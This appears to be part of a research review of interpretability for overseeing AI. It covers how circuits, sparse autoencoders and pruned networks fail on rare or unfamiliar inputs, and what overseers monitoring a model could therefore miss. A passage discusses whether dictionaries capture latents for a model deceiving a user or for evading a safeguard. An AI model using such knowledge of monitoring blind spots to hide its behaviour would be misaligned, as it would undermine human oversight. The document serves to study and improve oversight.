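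Another possible cause is that the 1,000 sentences used for the simplification contained no deep nesting. Plots of the keys and queries suggest that the full model may use extra directions for greater depths, and an SVD fitted to shallow sentences would tend to drop them. If so, the remedy would be to refit the proxy on broader data. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases but did not test it. Refitting would not help one-hot attention, which uses no data, and it might not help much if the missing feature is present in the data but weak.

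### From brackets to computer code

To see whether the gap also occurs with more natural data, Friedman and colleagues trained larger networks, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character of computer code. The training data were about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested no more than three deep. The tests used other Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each proxy was a version of the network with one attention head reduced by SVD.

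On characters that the full model predicted correctly, the proxies agreed with it more often in Java than in the other languages. This difference was statistically significant however many dimensions the proxies kept. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a network can often predict from the characters just before them, larger for closing brackets, and largest for names that had already appeared in the function. With one particular attention head simplified, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

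Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap. Friedman and colleagues think this is because, in code written by people, the surrounding text often reveals which bracket should come next, so the network depends less on exact matching. The gap grew somewhat when they used more bracket types and assigned them at random.

The figures for correct predictions exclude the full model's mistakes, which an overseer might care about most. The proxies agreed with the full model less often overall on characters it got wrong, even in familiar code. The gap in agreement between Java and other languages was also generally smaller on these characters.

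A further experiment used SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The simplified and original models showed no visible gap when the instructions combined a known verb with others in new ways, but showed a small, consistent gap when the sequences were longer than any in training. If a network handles a new verb the same way as the old ones, a simplification fitted to the old verbs also works for the new one.

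All these networks are tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They note that simplifying many at once might produce larger gaps.

### Searching for a circuit's worst inputs

Interpretability researchers often simplify a network by isolating a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they believe performs a particular task. To check a circuit, they run the network on one input but replace the activations passing through connections outside the circuit with activations from another input. If the circuit does perform the task, the network's output should hardly change. They usually report the average change over many inputs.

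Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the largest changes instead. They examined two published circuits from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and one from a four-layer transformer. The indirect-object circuit predicts the name of a recipient. For example, if Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone, the next word should be "Stephen". The greater-than circuit completes the end year of an event that began in, say, 1694. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

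For each circuit, they sampled a million pairs of inputs and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. The table gives the results when the replacement activations came from a closely matched input, as in the original studies of these circuits.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
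| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model gives nearly all its probability to one name, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 0.015%. In the example with Stephen and Jacob, the full model's top answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob".

The largest value in a million will always be well above the average, but the greater-than circuit's worst cases were harmless, as its most likely answers in the ten worst were all valid years. In a harsher test with freely paired inputs, the indirect-object circuit's average divergence rose to 5.15 and its maximum to 14.64. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this test is fair because the circuit is not supposed to depend on the place or the object.

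The circuit did particularly badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, and that the average could hide this because such contexts may be uncommon. But although extreme errors were rare in their data, each sentence used one of eight equally likely objects, so a quarter of the sentences mentioned a kiss or a necklace. They also wonder what would happen if someone were secretly planning to give an atomic bomb, but their data cannot answer this because none of the eight objects was dangerous.

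They also calculate that this kind of test needs 1,049 independent inputs for the divergence at the sample's 99.5th percentile to have a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This does not limit how large the divergence could be on the remaining 1% of inputs.

Researchers can check a small network on every input in a given region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this for image models in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using software that proves bounds on a network's output. They let each pixel vary slightly and checked whether a circuit's output always stayed within a set distance of the full model's. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits selected by testing sample inputs met this standard. When they required a proof at each step of the selection, every circuit met it, and the circuits were slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a standard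 set of small photographs, the average size rose from 16.5 to 19.2 components.

The proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit on that dataset, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling, and the method does not yet work for the largest models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to known images, not new kinds of image. But circuits of nearly the same size could avoid the sampled circuits' failures, which suggests that a circuit can be simple without failing in these ways.

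### Tests on larger language models

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as well as GPT-2 small. They created variants of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a network with the circuit disabled. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

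Across all four tasks, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The results depended heavily on the task. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, both circuits carried over in every pair.

Another of their experiments suggests that broader data can help. A circuit found on arithmetic problems scored −0.17 on the box task, worse than no circuit at all. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.70 on the box task and 0.92 on arithmetic, as high as the arithmetic circuit. The first circuit therefore failed on the box task for lack of examples rather than lack of size. But an equal mixture is a favourable test, because the method ranks connections by their average importance over all examples. Rai and colleagues warn that it may only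 partly recover a mechanism that few examples use.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, tests rarity more directly. The researchers used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of random words, such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and has to answer D. The logic is the same whichever words appear, so they could vary only how common the words were in the model's training data. They found circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All but the smallest model did the task with at least 93% accuracy at every level of word frequency.

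In the largest model, circuits found on common words were right 71.7% of the time on rarer words, compared with 92.1% for circuits found on rarer words and tested on common ones. The difference was in the same direction in the other four models, ranging from 5 to 14 percentage points. This looks like strong evidence that proxies fitted to common inputs do worse on rare ones.

The model seems to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, and Bayat Makou and colleagues favour the explanation that the common-word circuits keep too little of it. The circuits for rarer words were larger, with 3.2% of the largest model's connections compared with 2.5% for the most common words, and they contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Connections that the method selected for only one frequency level also improved performance at the other levels, almost as much as at their own.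 If this explanation is right, researchers might be able to narrow the gap by keeping a few more connections, without finding a separate mechanism for rare words.

The pattern did not hold on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a noun. In four of the five models, circuits found on common nouns did better on rarer nouns than circuits found on rarer nouns did on common ones. The rarer words in these experiments were only moderately rare, because the researchers had too few suitable words to include the rarest group in the main comparison.

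How a circuit was run affected its apparent accuracy far more than word frequency did. Many studies let every component in the circuit keep all its outgoing connections, including ones the method had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, which would hide almost any gap.

### Evidence that simplified accounts can carry over

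Some simplified accounts hold up well on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, would answer correctly. They started from a simple causal account of how the model solves a task, with a few intermediate variables, and used ordinary inputs to locate each variable in the model's activations. To assess a new input, they copied the relevant part of its activations into the model's runs on several ordinary inputs. If the outputs changed as the causal account predicted, they concluded that the model was using its usual method and would probably answer the new input correctly.

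Further tests changed the inputs in ways that should not matter, such as adding typing errors, translating names or replacing dollars with another currency. The causal method was the best predictor in 8 of 10 such tests. On the indirect-object task, its AUROC was 0.999 on ordinary inputs and 0.997 when the names came from another language, while the AUROC of the model's own confidence fell from 0.935 to 0.767. On a task about price ranges, changing the currency format lowered the AUROC of a linear probe on the last token of the prompt from 0.955 to 0.627, but lowered that of the causal method only from 0.907 to 0.856.

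The comparison suggests that it matters which details a simplification keeps. The probe used whatever best separated right answers from wrong ones on ordinary inputs, whereas the causal method used only features shown to affect the model's answers. The causal method needs a good causal account, and it had little or no advantage in ordinary conditions on an exam covering many subjects, where the available account was very incomplete. It also predicts only whether the model will be right, not what it will do. Still, a method that detects when the usual account no longer applies could help an overseer, even if the account itself is unfaithful on strange inputs.

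A proxy may help predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs without accurately describing its internal computation, so the two need to be tested separately. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports experiments on synthetic tasks where several rules fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs. Independently trained models tended to settle on one systematic rule or another, and their attention patterns on familiar inputs indicated which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones. Yet some of the attention heads whose patterns indicated a hierarchical rule worked against that rule when the model produced its answer.

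## Counting which rare concepts sparse autoencoders capture

Researchers can compare a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with a list of concepts and count how many are missing, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from features they had chosen.

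### A test with planted features

Korznikov and colleagues assigned each of 3,200 features a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and made every activation by adding up about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. The feature frequencies had a long tail, with the most common features active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The sparse autoencoders had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature, and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data. The researchers then compared each feature's direction with that of the most similar latent.

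They tested four SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the same number of latents for every activation. BatchTopK fixes the total for each batch, so some activations get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

All four sparse autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, although Matryoshka missed some of the most frequent features and recovered a few moderately frequent ones.

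An SAE can explain this much variance with so few features because the common ones are active so often. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. Latents that match no single feature can presumably explain much of the remaining variance, since in only 100 dimensions a mixture of wrong directions can come fairly close to the correct reconstruction. Comparing the four SAEs by explained variance alone would not have revealed that one of them had found about five times as many features as the others.

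Korznikov and colleagues also ran a control in which every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical directions). Rarity therefore cannot be the only cause of these three designs' failures.

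A feature's absolute frequency may still matter, because each design may fail below some minimum frequency. If the features recovered in the long-tailed test were the most common ones, the three weaker designs recovered features down to a frequency of roughly one activation in 35, and TopK down to roughly one in 1,100. Every feature in the control was active in one activation in 160, which is between these two cut-offs, so both results would fit this explanation. Further controls, with all the features more common or less common, would show whether such a minimum exists.

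The autoencoders had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents, which causes missing features in Michaud and colleagues' allocation model, does not explain these failures. Training must either have missed the solution that uses the true features or found another that reconstructs the activations about as well. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second explanation for the three weaker designs, whose looser limits on active latents allow more alternative solutions.

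*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) offers a reason why training is slow to find rare features. Averaged over the data, the update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active. For the same error, a feature present in one in 100,000 activations gets an average update 1,000 times smaller than a feature present in one in 100. The paper's training method divides out this factor, and the paper reports that it learns rare features better. One test uses 16,384 artificial features, with a latent available for each, and scores detection of the rarest quarter separately. A feature that occurs only a handful of times in the training data may still be hard to learn, because larger updates do not supply more examples.

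The planted features were independent, whereas real concepts often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and again found that the autoencoders reconstructed their inputs well but recovered the true features poorly. With 20 latents active, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.32. TopK explained 90% of the variance, with an average similarity of 0.64. These averages do not separate rare features from common ones.

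### Would the usual scores reveal the problem?

Real activations come with no list of the correct concepts to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores differ between a well-trained SAE and one that had been prevented from learning properly. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and forced each latent's direction to stay close to a random starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is extremely unlikely to be close to the direction of any given concept.

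A restricted JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal version. A restricted BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal version. That score measures how accurately a language model can use a written description of a latent to tell which texts activate the latent. In a test that edited latents to swap facts, such as moving Paris to Japan, the restricted BatchTopK SAE did as well as the normal one.

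Korznikov and colleagues describe the restricted SAEs as matching normally trained ones, which is somewhat generous. Across several kinds of restriction, the normal SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at isolating a known concept in a single latent in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing facts in 20 of 30. Training clearly helps, but a dictionary can lack the right directions and still score only a few points lower on the usual metrics. Those metrics would be even less sensitive to a few missing rare concepts. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its restricted versions stayed competitive with the normal one, so Korznikov and colleagues regard its success with planted features as an artefact of the artificial setting.

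### Boroughs, chemical elements and dictionary size

A partial list of concepts is enough to measure coverage if the model can be shown to have learned everything on it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used such lists in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to examine Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the model's middle layer. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in those activations.

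To find out whether a concept had its own latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt naming the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what activated each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

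They did not report whether the missing boroughs were the ones people write about least. They studied the effect of frequency using chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements mentioned often in that text almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely or never did not.

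For each SAE, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent. This threshold was similar across the four categories and always slightly lower than 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, which left about 12 million. In that SAE, a concept therefore had an even chance of having a latent if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When they multiplied each concept's frequency by N, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

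Templeton and colleagues suggest that this may be connected to Zipf's law, under which a concept's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. If latents go to the most common concepts first, as in the allocation model, ten times as many latents would reach concepts ten times rarer. They therefore expect that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

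The computation needed to train an SAE would rise faster than the number of latents. It is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training data. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the data for an SAE to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Reaching concepts ten times rarer would therefore take about 100 times as much computation, assuming that the share of dead latents stayed the same. Some of the added latents also represent finer versions of concepts that smaller dictionaries already cover. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

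This is the best evidence from a production model that SAEs miss rare concepts, but searching for names miscounts words with other meanings, such as "lead". The SAEs' training text was also very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a clear feature in the model or the model itself represented the concept weakly. Training an SAE on text with a different mix of subjects would help to distinguish these explanations.

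An SAE's reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. An overseer who searched the dictionary for a New York City latent would then find none, even though the reconstruction contains the model's information about the city. A separate test is needed to show whether a detector can still find harmful requests in a reconstruction.

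The relation between a concept's frequency and its capture also provides little evidence about whether dictionaries miss dangerous concepts in particular. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, flattery, flaws in computer code and biological weapons. People write about all of these fairly often, so based on frequency alone, a large dictionary would be expected to include them. It would leave out narrower concepts, perhaps such as a technique for evading a particular safeguard, but many more of the omitted concepts would be harmless than dangerous. Templeton and colleagues did not compare dangerous concepts with harmless ones of the same frequency.

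They also warn against reading too much into the latents they found, because a model that represents the idea of lying is not necessarily lying. A model's internal state while it deceives a user might differ from its state while it reads a novel about deception, and ordinary text might rarely produce the first state. A dictionary could then have many latents about deception but none specific to the behaviour an overseer wants to catch.

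### Comparing latents with human labels

Researchers can also count concepts using photographs, because people can label everything they see in them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the breast. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for latents that were active on the same photographs people had given a particular label.

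One attribute may be spread over several latents, so Klotz and colleagues' method can combine up to three. It starts with the latent that fits the label best, then adds others that activate on photographs the first one missed. The score, F1, balances two proportions: how many of the photographs that activate the latents have the attribute, and how many of the photographs with the attribute activate the latents. SAEs with more latents score higher by chance alone, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

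Every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same image representations, so the representations contained information about the attributes which the SAEs had not isolated in one latent or a small group of latents. This supports the conclusion from the London boroughs example that an SAE can lack a latent for something its model represents.

One SAE failed to capture some labelled attributes of birds, including purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four photographs that most strongly activated the latents matched to this label, and none showed a bird with purple underparts. They say the SAE missed this attribute because very few photographs in the collection have it. But this is a single example, and the SAE had only 256 latents, fewer than the number of labelled attributes. The method for matching latents to labels also had few photographs of purple underparts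 to work with, so it may have picked the wrong latents. The overall scores are averages across all attributes, so we can't tell from them whether the SAE generally did worse on rare ones.

Some failures were unrelated to rarity. The latents that matched "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange feathers underneath, so they had captured the colour but not its position. A latent that detects something slightly broader than its label could mislead an overseer as much as a missing one.

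More latents did not always help. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off with the change. With CLIP representations and the TopK design, as dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, they matched the labels better but their latents responded less reliably to the edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The best size for a language model may be quite different, because their collection of bird photographs is tiny compared with the text used for Claude 3 Sonnet. Still, a growing count of matched concepts is not enough to show that the latents detect those concepts.

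A rare concept that does have a latent may be represented about as reliably as a common one. *C²R* (2026) examines absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. A latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" if "snake" has its own latent. In an SAE trained with a method intended to reduce this problem, the latents for the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those for common letters such as S and C. If anything, absorption increased slightly with frequency. However, the comparison covered only 26 letters, and even X is common compared with the concepts missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries.

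### What the reconstruction leaves out

Checking SAEs against a list of concepts finds only the omissions that somebody thought to look for. Another approach is to study the reconstruction error itself, x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of this error they could predict from the original activation, using hundreds of SAEs trained on three language models.

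If an SAE is missing a feature, the resulting error should be recognisable because multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix predicts it. Suppose an activation has two entries, (a, b), and the SAE has learned to reconstruct only the first. The reconstruction is (a, 0) and the error is (0, b), which a fixed matrix can produce exactly from the activation. If the SAE instead makes mistakes in deciding which latents should be active, the error will generally be a more complicated function of the activation that no fixed matrix can predict.

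Engels and colleagues found that a fixed matrix could predict about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% depending on the model, the layer and the SAE. They could predict the size of the error even better, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation. The reason does not seem to be simply that SAEs make their reconstructions too small. That would also produce a linear error, but the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

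The linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs got larger, as expected if it came partly from features the smaller SAEs had not learned. For SAEs with the same number of active latents, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces much of the nonlinear part. To compare the two parts, they trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest.

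Larger SAEs also had the most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. These tokens may be rare or appear in unusual contexts, but Engels and colleagues did not test this. They assumed in a mathematical model that an SAE learns only the most common features, but did not report this as a finding.

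Some of their results count against the simplest version of that idea, that rare tokens are the main problem. A token's identity determines its frequency, so identity should then predict the size of the error well. Except in the first few layers, it predicted the error much less well than the full activation did. The language model's loss, which is high when text is hard to predict, was also a much worse predictor than the full activation. These results do not rule out rare concepts as a cause, because a common word can still carry a rare meaning in context.

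Their explanation for the persistent errors does not depend on rarity either. If larger dictionaries reduce only the error that comes from missing features, the remaining error will determine which tokens a large SAE reconstructs worst. These may be mostly tokens that are intrinsically hard to reconstruct, while the errors due to rare concepts could be comparatively small and spread over many tokens. Comparing each token's error with the frequency of its concepts, at several dictionary sizes, would show whether this is true.

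Researchers have also disagreed about how much harm these errors do. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction increased the language model's loss more than a random change of the same size. This suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important to the model. In two later studies, one with Jake Mendel and one with Daniel Lee, Stefan Heimersheim instead compared the errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, and the apparent excess harm disappeared.

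The likely reason is that a change in a completely random direction mostly alters things that have little effect on the model's output, so almost any realistic change looks harmful by comparison. Engels and colleagues also found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. On average, then, SAE errors seem about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, but they could still do serious damage on a few rare inputs.

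### Training SAEs to find rare concepts

If SAEs miss some concepts because they are rare in the training text, one remedy is to train on text where those concepts are common. Muhamed and colleagues use a small sample of text on a chosen subject to search a large collection for similar documents, then continue training a general SAE on what they find. In one experiment, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related text.

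They then listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly pushes the language model to produce, and counted a token as covered if it appeared in at least one list. The physics SAE covered a considerably larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE that had continued training on general text, and many of the extra tokens were physics terms. The same method also improved coverage of rare tokens in toxic text, a subject closer to an overseer's concerns. This coverage is an indirect measure, since it shows which words a latent promotes but not whether the SAE reconstructs the concept accurately.

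The method used to search for text affected how well the SAE worked on unfamiliar material. Searching by shared keywords worked reasonably well when the SAE was tested on physics papers, but much less well on physics questions and answers. Searching by similarity of meaning worked better on both. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on the papers but worsened them on the questions and answers, apparently because the SAE had adapted to the sample's format.

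Even within a single subject, ordinary training favours the most common concepts. The tilted loss is designed to counteract this. For a batch of N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

(1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(t · Lᵢ) )

where t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as t grows very large, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In effect, each example gets a weight proportional to exp(t · Lᵢ). The table shows what happens in a batch of 100 examples when 99 have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5.

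| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight on the difficult example |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 5 | 4.08 | Over 99.9% |

Muhamed and colleagues first tried the tilted loss on an SAE with only 64 latents, trained on a very small language model that writes children's stories. The tilted loss reduced the largest errors and made errors on rare tokens smaller and less variable, but it slightly raised the average error.

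Training the physics SAE with the tilted loss made rare tokens a larger share of the tokens it covered, and more tilt increased that share. This comparison set each SAE's total coverage to 100%, so it shows a shift towards rare tokens, not necessarily an increase in the total number covered. At the usual levels of sparsity, inserting the tilted SAE into the language model harmed its predictions about as little as inserting an ordinary specialised one. The tilted SAE's latents tended to be broader, though, which the authors consider useful for detecting rare concepts but less useful for precise control. The tilted loss also responds to any large error, whether or not it matters to an overseer, including errors on corrupted text or harmless oddities.

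The paper's best-known result, a gain of 12.5 percentage points in worst-group accuracy, came from specialised training without the tilted loss. The task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the classifier's training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. Its accuracy was about 24.4% on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Muhamed and colleagues then removed the latents that carried information about gender. This raised the worst group's accuracy to 76.0% with a general SAE and to 88.5% with a specialised one.

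Most of the difference between the two SAEs disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the latents, with figures of 89.0% and 89.5%. They also used labelled examples from all four groups to choose how many latents to remove, and an overseer might not have such examples. Gender is not a rare concept either, so the result is stronger evidence that specialised latents can allow cleaner edits than that they capture rare concepts.

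A further experiment shows more directly how missing latents can reduce accuracy. When Muhamed and colleagues kept only an eighth of the general SAE's latents, the worst group's accuracy fell to 48.6%, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1%. With specialised training, the same reduced SAE reached 78.8%, or 88.5% after the classifier was retrained. A small dictionary can therefore work well for a narrow purpose if its latents cover the right subject.

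*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) later developed the same idea by training SAEs entirely on medical text. It reports that their latents are more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope. It also concludes from the small remaining error that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for a single subject. The planted-feature experiments cast doubt on this, because SAEs with very different numbers of correct features explained the same amount of variance. A small error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned every feature needed.

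*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) leaves the general SAE unchanged and trains a second one on its errors in the chosen subject. The final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. Leaving the first SAE unchanged avoids the risk that further training will damage latents that already work. The findings of Engels and colleagues also support training on the error, which seems to contain features that the first SAE never learned. The second SAE may do less well on the nonlinear part of the error, which Engels and colleagues found harder for a new SAE to learn.

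These specialised methods all require someone to choose a subject. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative sample can make an SAE miss the relevant concepts. Physics papers and toxic comments are easy to collect, and an overseer worried about cyberattacks could collect text on that subject, but nobody can collect examples of a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined. Applying the tilted loss to general text would avoid choosing a subject, but Muhamed and colleagues tried this only with the tiny story-writing model, because training a large SAE from scratch takes a lot of compute.

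## Auditing compressed and distilled networks group by group

Checking a sparse autoencoder for missing concepts requires a list of concepts. It is easier to check a smaller network against the original, because researchers can give both the same inputs and see where their answers differ. They usually take a smaller network whose overall accuracy nearly matches the original's, then break the results down by class or type of input.

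A smaller network can be as accurate as the original and still disagree with it on many inputs. Let a be the share of inputs that the original gets right and the smaller network gets wrong, and b the share for which the reverse is true. The change in accuracy is b − a, but the networks disagree on at least a + b of the inputs. If a and b are both 3%, accuracy stays the same, but the networks disagree on at least 6% of inputs.

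### Pruned image classifiers

Pruning shrinks a network by setting its least important weights to zero. Engineers do this to save memory and computing time, not to explain the network, so audits of pruned networks are evidence about proxies only by analogy. The analogy is useful because pruning removes some of a network's capacity, and an audit can show on which inputs performance drops first.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known audit of this kind in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Their main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of four levels of pruning. They counted a test image as affected if the most common answer among the unpruned networks differed from the most common answer among the pruned ones. This method needs no correct labels because it compares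 the networks only with each other.

They also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. The last row of the table is for unpruned networks whose weights they rounded from 32 bits to 16.

| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
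| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The most heavily pruned networks changed their answer on 10.27% of the test images, but their accuracy also fell by four points, which would have been enough to show that they weren't equivalent to the originals. Accuracy stayed nearly constant only in the networks that lost 30% or 50% of their weights and in the rounded networks.

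Some of the apparent damage in those networks is probably chance. The test for each class used a 5% significance threshold, which about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass even if compression had no effect, so counts of 58 and 68 are weak evidence of damage. Rounding to 16 bits should hardly change a network's answers, yet it affected more images than removing 30% of the weights did. Many of these images may be near ties, where the most common answer could change with a new set of 30 networks. Comparing two sets of unpruned networks would show how many images change by chance. If about 2,000 do, pruning itself accounts for about 1,000 of the affected images at the 70% level and 3,000 at the 90% level.

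The 170 classes affected at the 50% level are harder to dismiss, because overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. The damage was also concentrated, as the significantly affected classes that did worse than average lost far more than the other affected classes gained.

To find out what the affected images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. About 59% of the affected images contained several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Blurring and similar defects were no more common in the affected images than in the others. Unpruned networks correctly classified only 40% of the affected images, compared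 with 77% of all images.

Most of these images seem to be borderline cases that even the original network classifies unreliably. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms the "long tail" of less frequent examples, and report that in a collection of celebrity faces, it disproportionately affected images with uncommon attributes. But the ImageNet survey measured how ambiguous the images were, not how rare, and a photograph of several objects is not unusual.

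The results on unfamiliar images are clearer. Networks with 90% of their weights removed were about 5% less accurate, in relative terms, than unpruned networks on ordinary images. The gap grew to 40% on images with shot noise, a kind of speckling. It depended heavily on the kind of change, and was only 8% on images with altered brightness.

### Rare diseases

Medical images allow a more direct test of rarity, because some diseases are far less common than others. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions. Their X-ray training set had 44,625 images labelled "no finding" but only 88 of pneumomediastinum, in which air collects in the middle of the chest. They used two network designs, compared four ways of choosing which weights to remove, and removed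 up to 95% of them.

With every method, rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their score at lighter levels of pruning than common classes did, and lost more of it at the 95% level. An earlier study had found the same pattern for one method, so Khalid and colleagues conclude that it is a general consequence of pruning. They suggest that a network has many overlapping ways to recognise a common disease and fewer for a rare one, so pruning more easily damages its ability to recognise the rare one.

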